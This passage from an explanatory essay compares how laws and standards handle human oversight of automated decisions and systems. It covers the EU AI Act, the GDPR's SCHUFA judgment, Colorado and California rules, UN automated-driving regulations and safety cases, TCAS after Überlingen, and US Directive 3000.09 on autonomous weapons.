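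In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseers need only be switches. Article 14 requires gates only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and the later one for AI in products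 that already fall under EU safety law. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules.

### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's federal government links the need for a human decision-maker most directly to the stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that either assist or replace an official's judgment. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate impacts that can probably be reversed in a short time. Level III decisions have high impacts that are difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are irreversible.

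Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and a person must make the final decision. This is close to what supporters of human decisions ask for, and it has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how sophisticated the technology is. One weakness is that the department answers the questions about its own system, although it must publish the results. Another is that a decision is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the error.

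In American medicine, the clinician's role helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, decision support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The mammogram software in the first section fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it is a medical device even though it only advises.

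For software to pass the independent-review test, its developer should explain in plain language which data it uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in validation. A tool that recommends a lower dose and displays the patient's kidney results next to the relevant guideline has a good chance of passing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't pass, because a clinician who has to act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

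The FDA's test requires that a clinician be able to check the software's recommendations, but not that she actually do so. The software would still pass if every doctor in a hospital ignored the explanations and accepted every recommendation.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU but has reversed its default rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by fully automated means, with tighter restrictions where the decision uses sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so these duties still apply when a person only gives a token signature.

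The two laws differ mainly in what must happen before a bank refuses the applicant from the first section, whose file contains someone else's missed payment. A bank in the EU needs one of the exceptions before it can automate the decision, while a British bank can usually automate it without one and provide a reviewer if the applicant complains. Providing a reviewer only after a complaint costs far less, since most people don't complain. But some stay silent because they assume the computer was right, and even a successful complaint may come too late to save a house purchase.

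### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues that people can't do what rules like these expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and drew on experiments in which people missed a system's errors or overrode it when it was right. He wrote that the policies rely on "an uninterrogated assumption" about people's ability to oversee algorithms (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

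The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length, explains why this job is so hard. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. The person can't repeat the machine's work in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and can miss subtle errors because they look acceptable too.

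Green also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. If a risk model is so unreliable that the public would never let it decide alone, an agency can add a human reviewer, use the model anyway, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability". Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe.

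IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, fits this pattern. According to the EDPS, the providers relied on oncologists to catch its errors, and some of its recommendations were unsafe. Many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations. The doctors' presence made it easier to release a system that needed more testing.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies, not have them remove people and let the algorithms run. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

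His objection is strongest against rules that rely on people to catch errors, as Article 14 does. It has less force against the claim that institutions owe people a human judgment, because a mistaken judgment can still be a human one. It still has some force there, because if officials nearly always adopt what the system recommends, the people affected are getting the system's judgment, even though an official signs it.

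### Conditions for effective oversight

Defenders of oversight reply that it fails when organisations do it badly. The EDPS adopts the four conditions from Sterz et al., which Faas et al. also use, and explains what an employer must do to meet each one. Much of its paper is about organisations that assigned a person to oversight and then made the job impossible.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. This arrangement would still have met a rule that required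 only a person with the power to override.

To do better, an office has to provide several things at once:

- **Competence.** Overseers need training in the task and in the system's weaknesses. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often didn't know how to use the scores from a tool that predicts partner violence, and some followed them uncritically.
- **Information.** The system should show how confident it is and what its output rests on. An explanation isn't enough by itself, because a simple and plausible one can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.
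- **Authority.** Overseers must be able to overrule the system without fearing for their jobs.
- **Time.** Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment. Judging whether the driver is committing an offence takes longer, and the employer has to allow for that.

Reviewers' motivation also matters. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data and sent out debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and could stop them, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without reviewing them properly. Training wouldn't have solved this, because the employees were doing what their managers rewarded.

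The AI Act's rule on assigning overseers mentions competence, training, authority and support, but not time. This is a serious omission, because automation is supposed to save time. Suppose a system produces 600 decisions a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day, or about seven full-time reviewers. An office that bought the system to save on staff will be tempted to employ one reviewer, who would then have less than a minute for each decision.

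Those who give this reply therefore concede much of what Green says. The EDPS itself warns that relying on people can discourage proper testing. It treats oversight as one of several safeguards, and says it can't make up for a defective system. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an organisation must prove before it uses a system. Green would keep a system out of use until the agency has shown that its overseers can do the job, whereas most current rules let an organisation go ahead once it has put the required people and procedures in place.

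Even an office that meets every condition may not give people what the moral argument requires. Sterz and the EDPS designed the conditions to reduce risk, and an overseer can do that well by watching for patterns and opening only the suspicious files. The claimant whose son was in hospital may have a file that looks ordinary, so the overseer may never open it.

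## The view that a system that does the task needs its own safety rules

Rules on human oversight depend on someone being there to oversee the system. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody who could brake, and its passenger may be asleep, blind or a child. A law requiring a person to correct the car's mistakes would protect no one, because nobody on board could comply. People who take this view conclude that the manufacturer should have to show that the system itself is safe before it carries anyone, and to keep showing it for as long as the cars are on the road.

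Another reason they put the duty on the manufacturer is that cars running the same software share the same faults, unlike human drivers, whose bad habits differ. A driver who brakes for a cyclist that the car has missed protects that cyclist, but another car with the same software may miss the next one. Only the company that maintains the software can correct the fault in every car. The company also keeps changing the software, so last year's safety evidence may no longer apply to the cars on the road today.

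*Automated driving safety validation* (2020), by the French government directorates DGITM and DGEC, made an early version of this argument. It called for common safety rules and an efficient way to validate systems once the driver is no longer the fallback. The EU later reached a similar conclusion about rules for drivers. Its regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, states that driver availability monitoring should not apply to these vehicles, which have no driver to monitor.

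The argument for separate safety rules suits driving because people largely agree on what a safe trip is. It is harder to apply to benefits decisions, such as one about a claimant who missed two appointments while her son was in hospital. A benefits office could test its software against thousands of past decisions, but this would show only whether the software matches those decisions, not whether they were right. Someone can therefore want separate safety rules for driverless cars and still want a person to decide about benefits.

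### The two UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a treaty under which national authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to another treaty that also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

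R185 is not yet in force anywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of about one month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, R185 will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It won't bind members that have objected or given notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

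GTR 26 has been on the UN's register since the day of the vote. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Registration creates no duties for carmakers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start its own process for bringing the text into national law, and must tell WP.29 why if it finds it can't.

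The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text of GTR 26 into its rules (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*). Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and GTR 26 sets no numerical thresholds. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

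### What a manufacturer has to show

Under both texts, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling safety during development, production and the years after sale. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company must examine it periodically. An auditor might ask who can delay a software release, or what happens to a test driver's report of a near miss. These questions matter because a test covers only one version of the software, and the company will produce many more.

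The central document is the safety case, in which the manufacturer has to describe the ODD, identify the hazards within it, and show with claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Test results alone aren't enough. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company, proposed a similar process for what it calls LSAVs, and said the argument has to show why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim of acceptable safety. Under its proposal, the manufacturer would submit a safety case for the vehicle, and the operator would submit another for the place where it runs.

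Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car can stop for a pedestrian standing in the road at night. The car travels at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to react, the car covers 7 metres before it starts to brake, then another 14 metres before it stops, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The claim therefore holds only if the system reliably detects pedestrians more than 21 metres away in the dark. Track tests with dummies can support this, but the manufacturer also has to argue that the dummies resemble real pedestrians, including those in black coats, and that the brakes achieve the same deceleration on wet roads. If either argument fails, the original claim fails too, even if every test result was accurate.

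The manufacturer also has to plan for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead when the car is going too fast for any braking system to stop it in time. The manufacturer might make the car slow down beside parked vans, or argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. For collisions that the system can't avoid, the January 2026 draft that Sidley quotes requires it to "aim to mitigate" their severity.

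The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. But its results are useful only if the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones, so the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. The authority can demand demonstrations or more tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. It also recommends that manufacturers test the system with people who resemble its likely users, not just with engineers.

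UN News says the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, while the law firm Shoosmiths describes a "competent and careful" one. The word "careful" matters because a competent driver may still be in a hurry. Neither text sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of injuries per million kilometres. Sidley quotes general requirements instead, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Assessors can apply these to both a motorway bus and a city taxi, but two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

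Manufacturers must also monitor their systems after sale, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. Each vehicle must have a recorder that stores data about the automated driving in a standard format, so that investigators can retrieve it after a crash.

### What is left for the user

R185 distinguishes features that need a fallback user from features that don't, roughly the line between SAE Levels 3 and 4. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before handing over, and must bring the vehicle to what the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition if the user is unavailable or doesn't respond. J3016 doesn't require manufacturers to provide for such a stop at Level 3, but R185 does. If the user fell asleep, the journey would be interrupted,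 but the car wouldn't be left without a driver.

The rules for the handover still have gaps. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in autumn 2026. The system would keep the car under safe control until the handover was complete, gradually reduce its steering and braking as the user took over, and increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. If time ran out and the user still wasn't properly engaged, the system would have to end the handover and tell the user why.

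The proposals would also change how the system judges whether a user is "suitably engaged". The adopted text relies partly on contact with the steering wheel and on whether the user is looking at an area relevant to driving. Someone watching a film might pass that test by keeping one hand on the wheel and glancing up. The proposals would require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover.

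Another amendment concerns features that need no fallback user. Its proposers fear that manufacturers could misread the current text as requiring the system to begin a handover whenever someone in the car asks for one, even a passenger who has been drinking. They want the system to begin a handover only if it can establish that the person is available to drive.

### How the older UN rules rely on the driver

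The UN already had rules for two kinds of system that share the work with a driver. Regulation No. 171 (R171), in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance, which is supervised Level 2 automation. It states that such systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver" and that the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. R171 therefore requires the system to monitor the driver. If the driver looks away for more than a few seconds, the system must issue increasingly urgent warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it must stop the car.

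Regulation No. 157 (R157), in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original text (copy on MarkLines) limited the speed to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must manage all situations while it is active, including failures, and must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

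R157 is more specific than R185 about how well the system must drive. For example, its guidance on cars that cut in models a skilled driver who perceives the risk in 0.4 seconds, starts braking 0.75 seconds later and brakes at up to 0.774 g. The system should avoid the collisions that this driver would avoid. Such a model is practical for one lane of a motorway, where there are only a few kinds of dangerous situation. Modelling the situations that a taxi meets in a city would take far longer and would still leave some out.

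R157 also requires the car to switch off films and other non-driving displays as soon as it asks the driver to take over, according to the copy on Lexploria. The same four governments and the safety council have asked WP.29's working group to add a similar requirement to R185, which did not carry over this protection from R157.

| UN rule and feature | What the person must do | What the system must do | If the person doesn't respond |
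|---|---|---|---|
| R171, driver control assistance (Level 2) | Watch the road at all times and correct the system | Steer and control speed within its limits, and monitor the driver's attention | System warns the driver, then stops the car |
| R157, lane keeping (Level 3) | Stay available and take over on request | Drive in all situations while active, and check that the driver is available | System stops the car |
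| R185, feature with a fallback user | Stay available and take over on request | Perform the whole driving task within its ODD, and check readiness before a handover | System brings the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition |
| R185, feature without a fallback user | Nothing while the system drives | Perform the whole driving task within its ODD, and handle failures itself | Safety doesn't depend on a response |

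Under R171, the manufacturer can meet part of its duty by making the driver pay attention. R185 largely removes that option. The manufacturer may still assign tasks to a user, but it must also provide for cases where the user doesn't do them.

### UL 4600 and credit for human intervention

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Like the UN texts, it requires a safety case and sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also lists many hazards and pitfalls for manufacturers to consider, so that they don't overlook them.

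In safety engineering, taking credit for something means counting on it to reduce the risk. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the manufacturer assumes that a person will catch nine out of ten such faults. The manufacturer can then claim one uncaught fault in 100,000 hours. If people actually catch only half, an uncaught fault occurs once in 20,000 hours, five times as often as claimed, even though the software is the same.

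UL 4600 doesn't let a manufacturer take this credit for a driver, since the vehicles it covers don't have one. Other people may still contribute to safety, such as a remote assistant or a technician who cleans the sensors. If the safety case depends on them, the manufacturer needs evidence that they will do their part, just as it needs evidence that a brake or a camera will work. A procedure in a manual shows what the technician should do, but the manufacturer also needs to know how often technicians skip it.

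### China's mandatory standard

China has gone further than the UN texts by making detailed requirements compulsory. Its national standard GB 44721-2026 covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, and a Chinese delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

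These details matter most at Level 3, where the system must perform a manoeuvre to reduce the risk if the fallback user doesn't take over. It must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The user must be able to intervene throughout the manoeuvre, and can reactivate the feature afterwards only by restarting the vehicle's powertrain. The duties are similar at Level 4, but the places to stop also include a safe area away from the road.

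A Level 3 car that meets this standard has to do much of what SAE expects of a Level 4 car when something goes wrong. The user still has to respond to takeover requests, but the manufacturer must also design the car to handle cases where the user doesn't respond.

Until the standard applies, China is admitting Level 3 cars through a trial programme. In *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, 武 (2026) reported for the business news outlet Yicai that the first two approved models began trials in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing in December 2025. According to the headline of another Yicai article linked on that page, the new standard has a 17-page annex on the safety case.

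### A safety case written by the company that profits

A manufacturer that has spent billions on a driverless car wants to sell it, and it also writes the document meant to show whether the car is safe. That document can be misleading even if the manufacturer is honest. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

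A 2006 aviation disaster supports her view. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had led the work on a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that destroyed it, and an independent adviser approved their work.

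Defenders of safety cases reply that outsiders now have more ways to check them. Where vehicles need type approval, an authority must be satisfied before the manufacturer can sell the car, and it can run its own tests. But the draft guidance doesn't require test laboratories to be accredited, and it allows confirmatory testing in simulation. If the authority uses the manufacturer's own simulator, it may repeat the manufacturer's mistakes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has also pointed out that some requirements in R185 have no matching provisions for assessing them, so an assessor may have little evidence beyond the manufacturer's claims that those requirements are met.

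"End-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do, could make the assessor's job harder. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider these systems, warning that outsiders have limited insight into how such a model decides and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Yet guidance that SAE International proposed in May 2026 would require a root-cause analysis of any collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. A manufacturer could retrain its model until the collision no longer happened in simulation, without being able to explain why it had happened.

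Audits are better at finding a careless company than a mistaken argument. An auditor can discover that managers overruled the safety team or that nobody read the test drivers' reports. But a conscientious company could pass the same audit with a wrong assumption about how pedestrians behave at night, because its staff followed every procedure for recording that assumption.

Data from cars in use are harder to dismiss, since an unexpected crash shows that something in the safety case may be wrong. But the manufacturer collects the data and has to report only what the rules require. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International noted in April 2026 that the UN text doesn't require a report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place. So the manufacturer might not have to report a car that stops just beyond a blind bend unless something hits it.

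Authorities could learn more from signs of danger that appear before a crash. The European Commission presented a test of such signs in October 2026, using SHRP2, a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. SHRP2 records human drivers, so the signs might work less well for automated cars, which may crash in different ways. If they do work for automated cars, an authority could challenge a safety case before anyone was hurt, but it would need the measurements themselves, not just the manufacturer's summary.

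## The view that advice people usually follow should be governed as a decision

Some lawyers and regulators would apply some or all of the rules on automated decisions to advice that people usually follow. A bank that uses a model to recommend loan decisions can claim that a person refused a loan as long as an officer signs the letter, unlike the maker of a driverless car, which has no driver to hold responsible for braking late. These lawyers and regulators think the signature should count for little if the officer nearly always signs what the model recommends.

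Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and the officer refuses 990 of them. Those 990 people would have received the same letter if the bank had sent it automatically. A law that covers only automatic refusals would give them no right to an explanation or a review, because a person took the last step. Under the do-nothing test this is decision support, since no letter goes out unless the officer acts. But she usually does act, and then the model's output determines the outcome in nearly every case.

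If a rule applies only when software makes the final decision, a bank can also avoid it by hiring someone to sign off on the software's output. This lets the organisation that the law is meant to restrain choose whether the law applies to it.

This argument is about which cases the rules cover, not what the rules should require. The EU prohibits advice that counts as an automated decision, with some exceptions. For such advice, Colorado requires the company to notify, explain and review, but lets it keep using the tool. Colorado's version is easier to accept because wrongly classifying a harmless tool only adds some paperwork for the company.

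### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a large step towards this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

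The Court read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The score rested solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's software produced it without human help. The Court concluded that the score significantly affected OQ because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score plays a determining role, and producing it is itself a decision.

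The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, because it wouldn't have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could have asked both companies and still not found out why she had been refused.

The judgment places a decision earlier in the process, before any bank employee is involved. The Court therefore never had to assess how carefully the employees worked, and it did not hold that they were rubber stamps. But this makes a score's status depend heavily on how the lender behaves afterwards. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that whether a score is a decision was the less clear part of the case, and that the Court settled it using the Wiesbaden court's description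 of lenders. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does, and the agency may not know which. The Court also gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score.

SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful in these circumstances unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law contained one, because the relevant provision regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent this question back to the Wiesbaden court.

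In February 2025, the CJEU added to the duty to explain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

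In October 2023, shortly before the SCHUFA judgment, EU lawmakers avoided the word "solely" in a directive on consumer credit. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and let consumers ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender can't escape this duty by having an employee sign off on the automated result. But the directive covers only credit, so it doesn't help someone whom an employer rejected based on a vendor's score.

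### California and Colorado

Two American states, one of them California, have rules covering both hiring and lending that depend on how much a system influences the decision. California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered output that was a "key factor" in a person's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped this before finalising the rules in 2025.

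The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing, insurance or similar opportunity. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, observes that this definition doesn't address the human's role.

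The statute left the details to the state's Department of Law, which had trouble deciding how much influence an output must have for the law to apply. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards. Under the first, the law covers an output unless its impact was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, the law covers an output only if it was a substantial factor, and a company can show that it wasn't by proving that a competent person with authority reviewed substantial other information.

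The October draft settled on a standard closer to California's but added a presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). If the person deciding sees the tool's output and the decision matches it, the draft presumes that the tool influenced the decision unless the company proves otherwise. The department adopted final rules on 19 November. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI temporarily restricts enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

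Suppose an employer's software ranks 100 applicants and recommends interviewing the top 20. A recruiter makes the final choice, and her decision matches the recommendation for 95 of the 100. Whether the law applies depends on how she makes her decisions.

| Test | She reads only the ranking | She reads every application and can depart from the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| California | Covered, because she analyses no other information | Not covered, provided she also understands how to interpret the ranking |
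| Colorado | Covered, because the ranking affects who gets an interview | Under the October draft, presumed covered for the 95 matching decisions, unless the employer proves otherwise |

Neither state limits how often a person may agree with the software. In California, 95 matches might make an investigator suspicious, but a recruiter who does her job properly takes the tool outside the rules even if she agrees every time. Colorado's draft looks at one decision at a time. For example, it presumes that a tool that scores employees for promotion influences the decision even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

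California's test usefully encourages employers to make the recruiter's review real, because doing so lets them avoid the rules. But an employer can also avoid them by writing a procedure that requires recruiters to read every application and never checking whether they do. Colorado's test is harder to escape this way. It also covers some careful recruiters, but an applicant rejected by one may still want to know that a machine had ranked her 83rd.

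That applicant would receive an explanation within thirty days. She could correct false data about herself and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". As written, Colorado's law therefore allows the system to heavily influence the first decision but not the human review.

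The two states also differ from the EU on who owes the explanation. After SCHUFA, the company that produces the score can owe it. In Colorado, the employer remains responsible even if a staffing firm runs the tool, and the developer must give the employer the information it needs. This should close the gap that worried the CJEU, unless the developer withholds the important parts as trade secrets, which the statute allows.

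Colorado's statute has other gaps. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, but a summary that omits two years of relevant experience can lead to a rejection just as a low score can. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department has also said the law doesn't bind state and local governments. The benefits claimant whose son was in hospital would have no rights under it against a public office.

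### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Aviation law makes some advice mandatory. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates whether they are about to come too close. If so, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

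On most airliners the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, calls for, so by the do-nothing test TCAS only gives advice. Its instructions are even called advisories. But international rules now require pilots to follow them at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots therefore have very little say in the decision they carry out.

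These rules were less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

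In their 2004 report, the German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as immediate causes. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so a crew could reasonably conclude that the controller's instructions took priority. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of the one from TCAS.

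Überlingen doesn't show that people should always obey the machine, because the danger there arose from two instructions that formed a pair. The Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed, so leaving one crew free to disregard its instruction made it dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs. A recruiter who disregards a ranking doesn't endanger anyone in this way. Pilots also have only seconds to respond, and they can't see what the other crew's display shows.

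Pilots must follow TCAS instructions, and aviation authorities regulate the equipment with matching strictness. They certify it, prescribe how pilots train for it, and required a revised version after analysts found weaknesses in how it reversed its instructions when one aircraft didn't comply. Airbus has since built autopilots that fly the manoeuvre themselves. That moves the system from support to supervised automation, but the change is smaller than it sounds because pilots already had a strict duty to comply. The authorities already regulate this advice according to how much depends on it, as supporters of this view want.

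### Targeting software and Directive 3000.09

Armed forces use software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Nobody is obliged to follow the advice, but an officer under pressure may follow it anyway.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is a US Department of Defense policy first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, so a switch in Baum and Laux's sense doesn't change a weapon's category. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and prioritise potential targets.

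Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

The directive covers targeting software only if it is part of a weapon system. Software in a missile launcher that suggests targets to the operator is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's general requirements apply. Software at a headquarters that produces a list of targets for officers to approve and pass on to aircrews isn't part of a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply. Neither case requires the senior review, because a person formally selects the target. The classification would not change even if an officer approved 95 out of 100 recommendations after a few seconds each.

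In *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham reported for +972 Magazine, citing anonymous sources, that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its tools only assist analysts, who must examine each target independently. The American directive doesn't bind Israel, but an American headquarters could work the way Abraham's sources described without its software falling under the directive.

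The influence can also start well before a recommendation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radar and social media. Palantir says the product can alert operators when conditions they have set are met. An officer who reviews only what the software flags can reject a bad target, but he won't consider evidence it didn't flag, such as a school bus outside the building an hour earlier.

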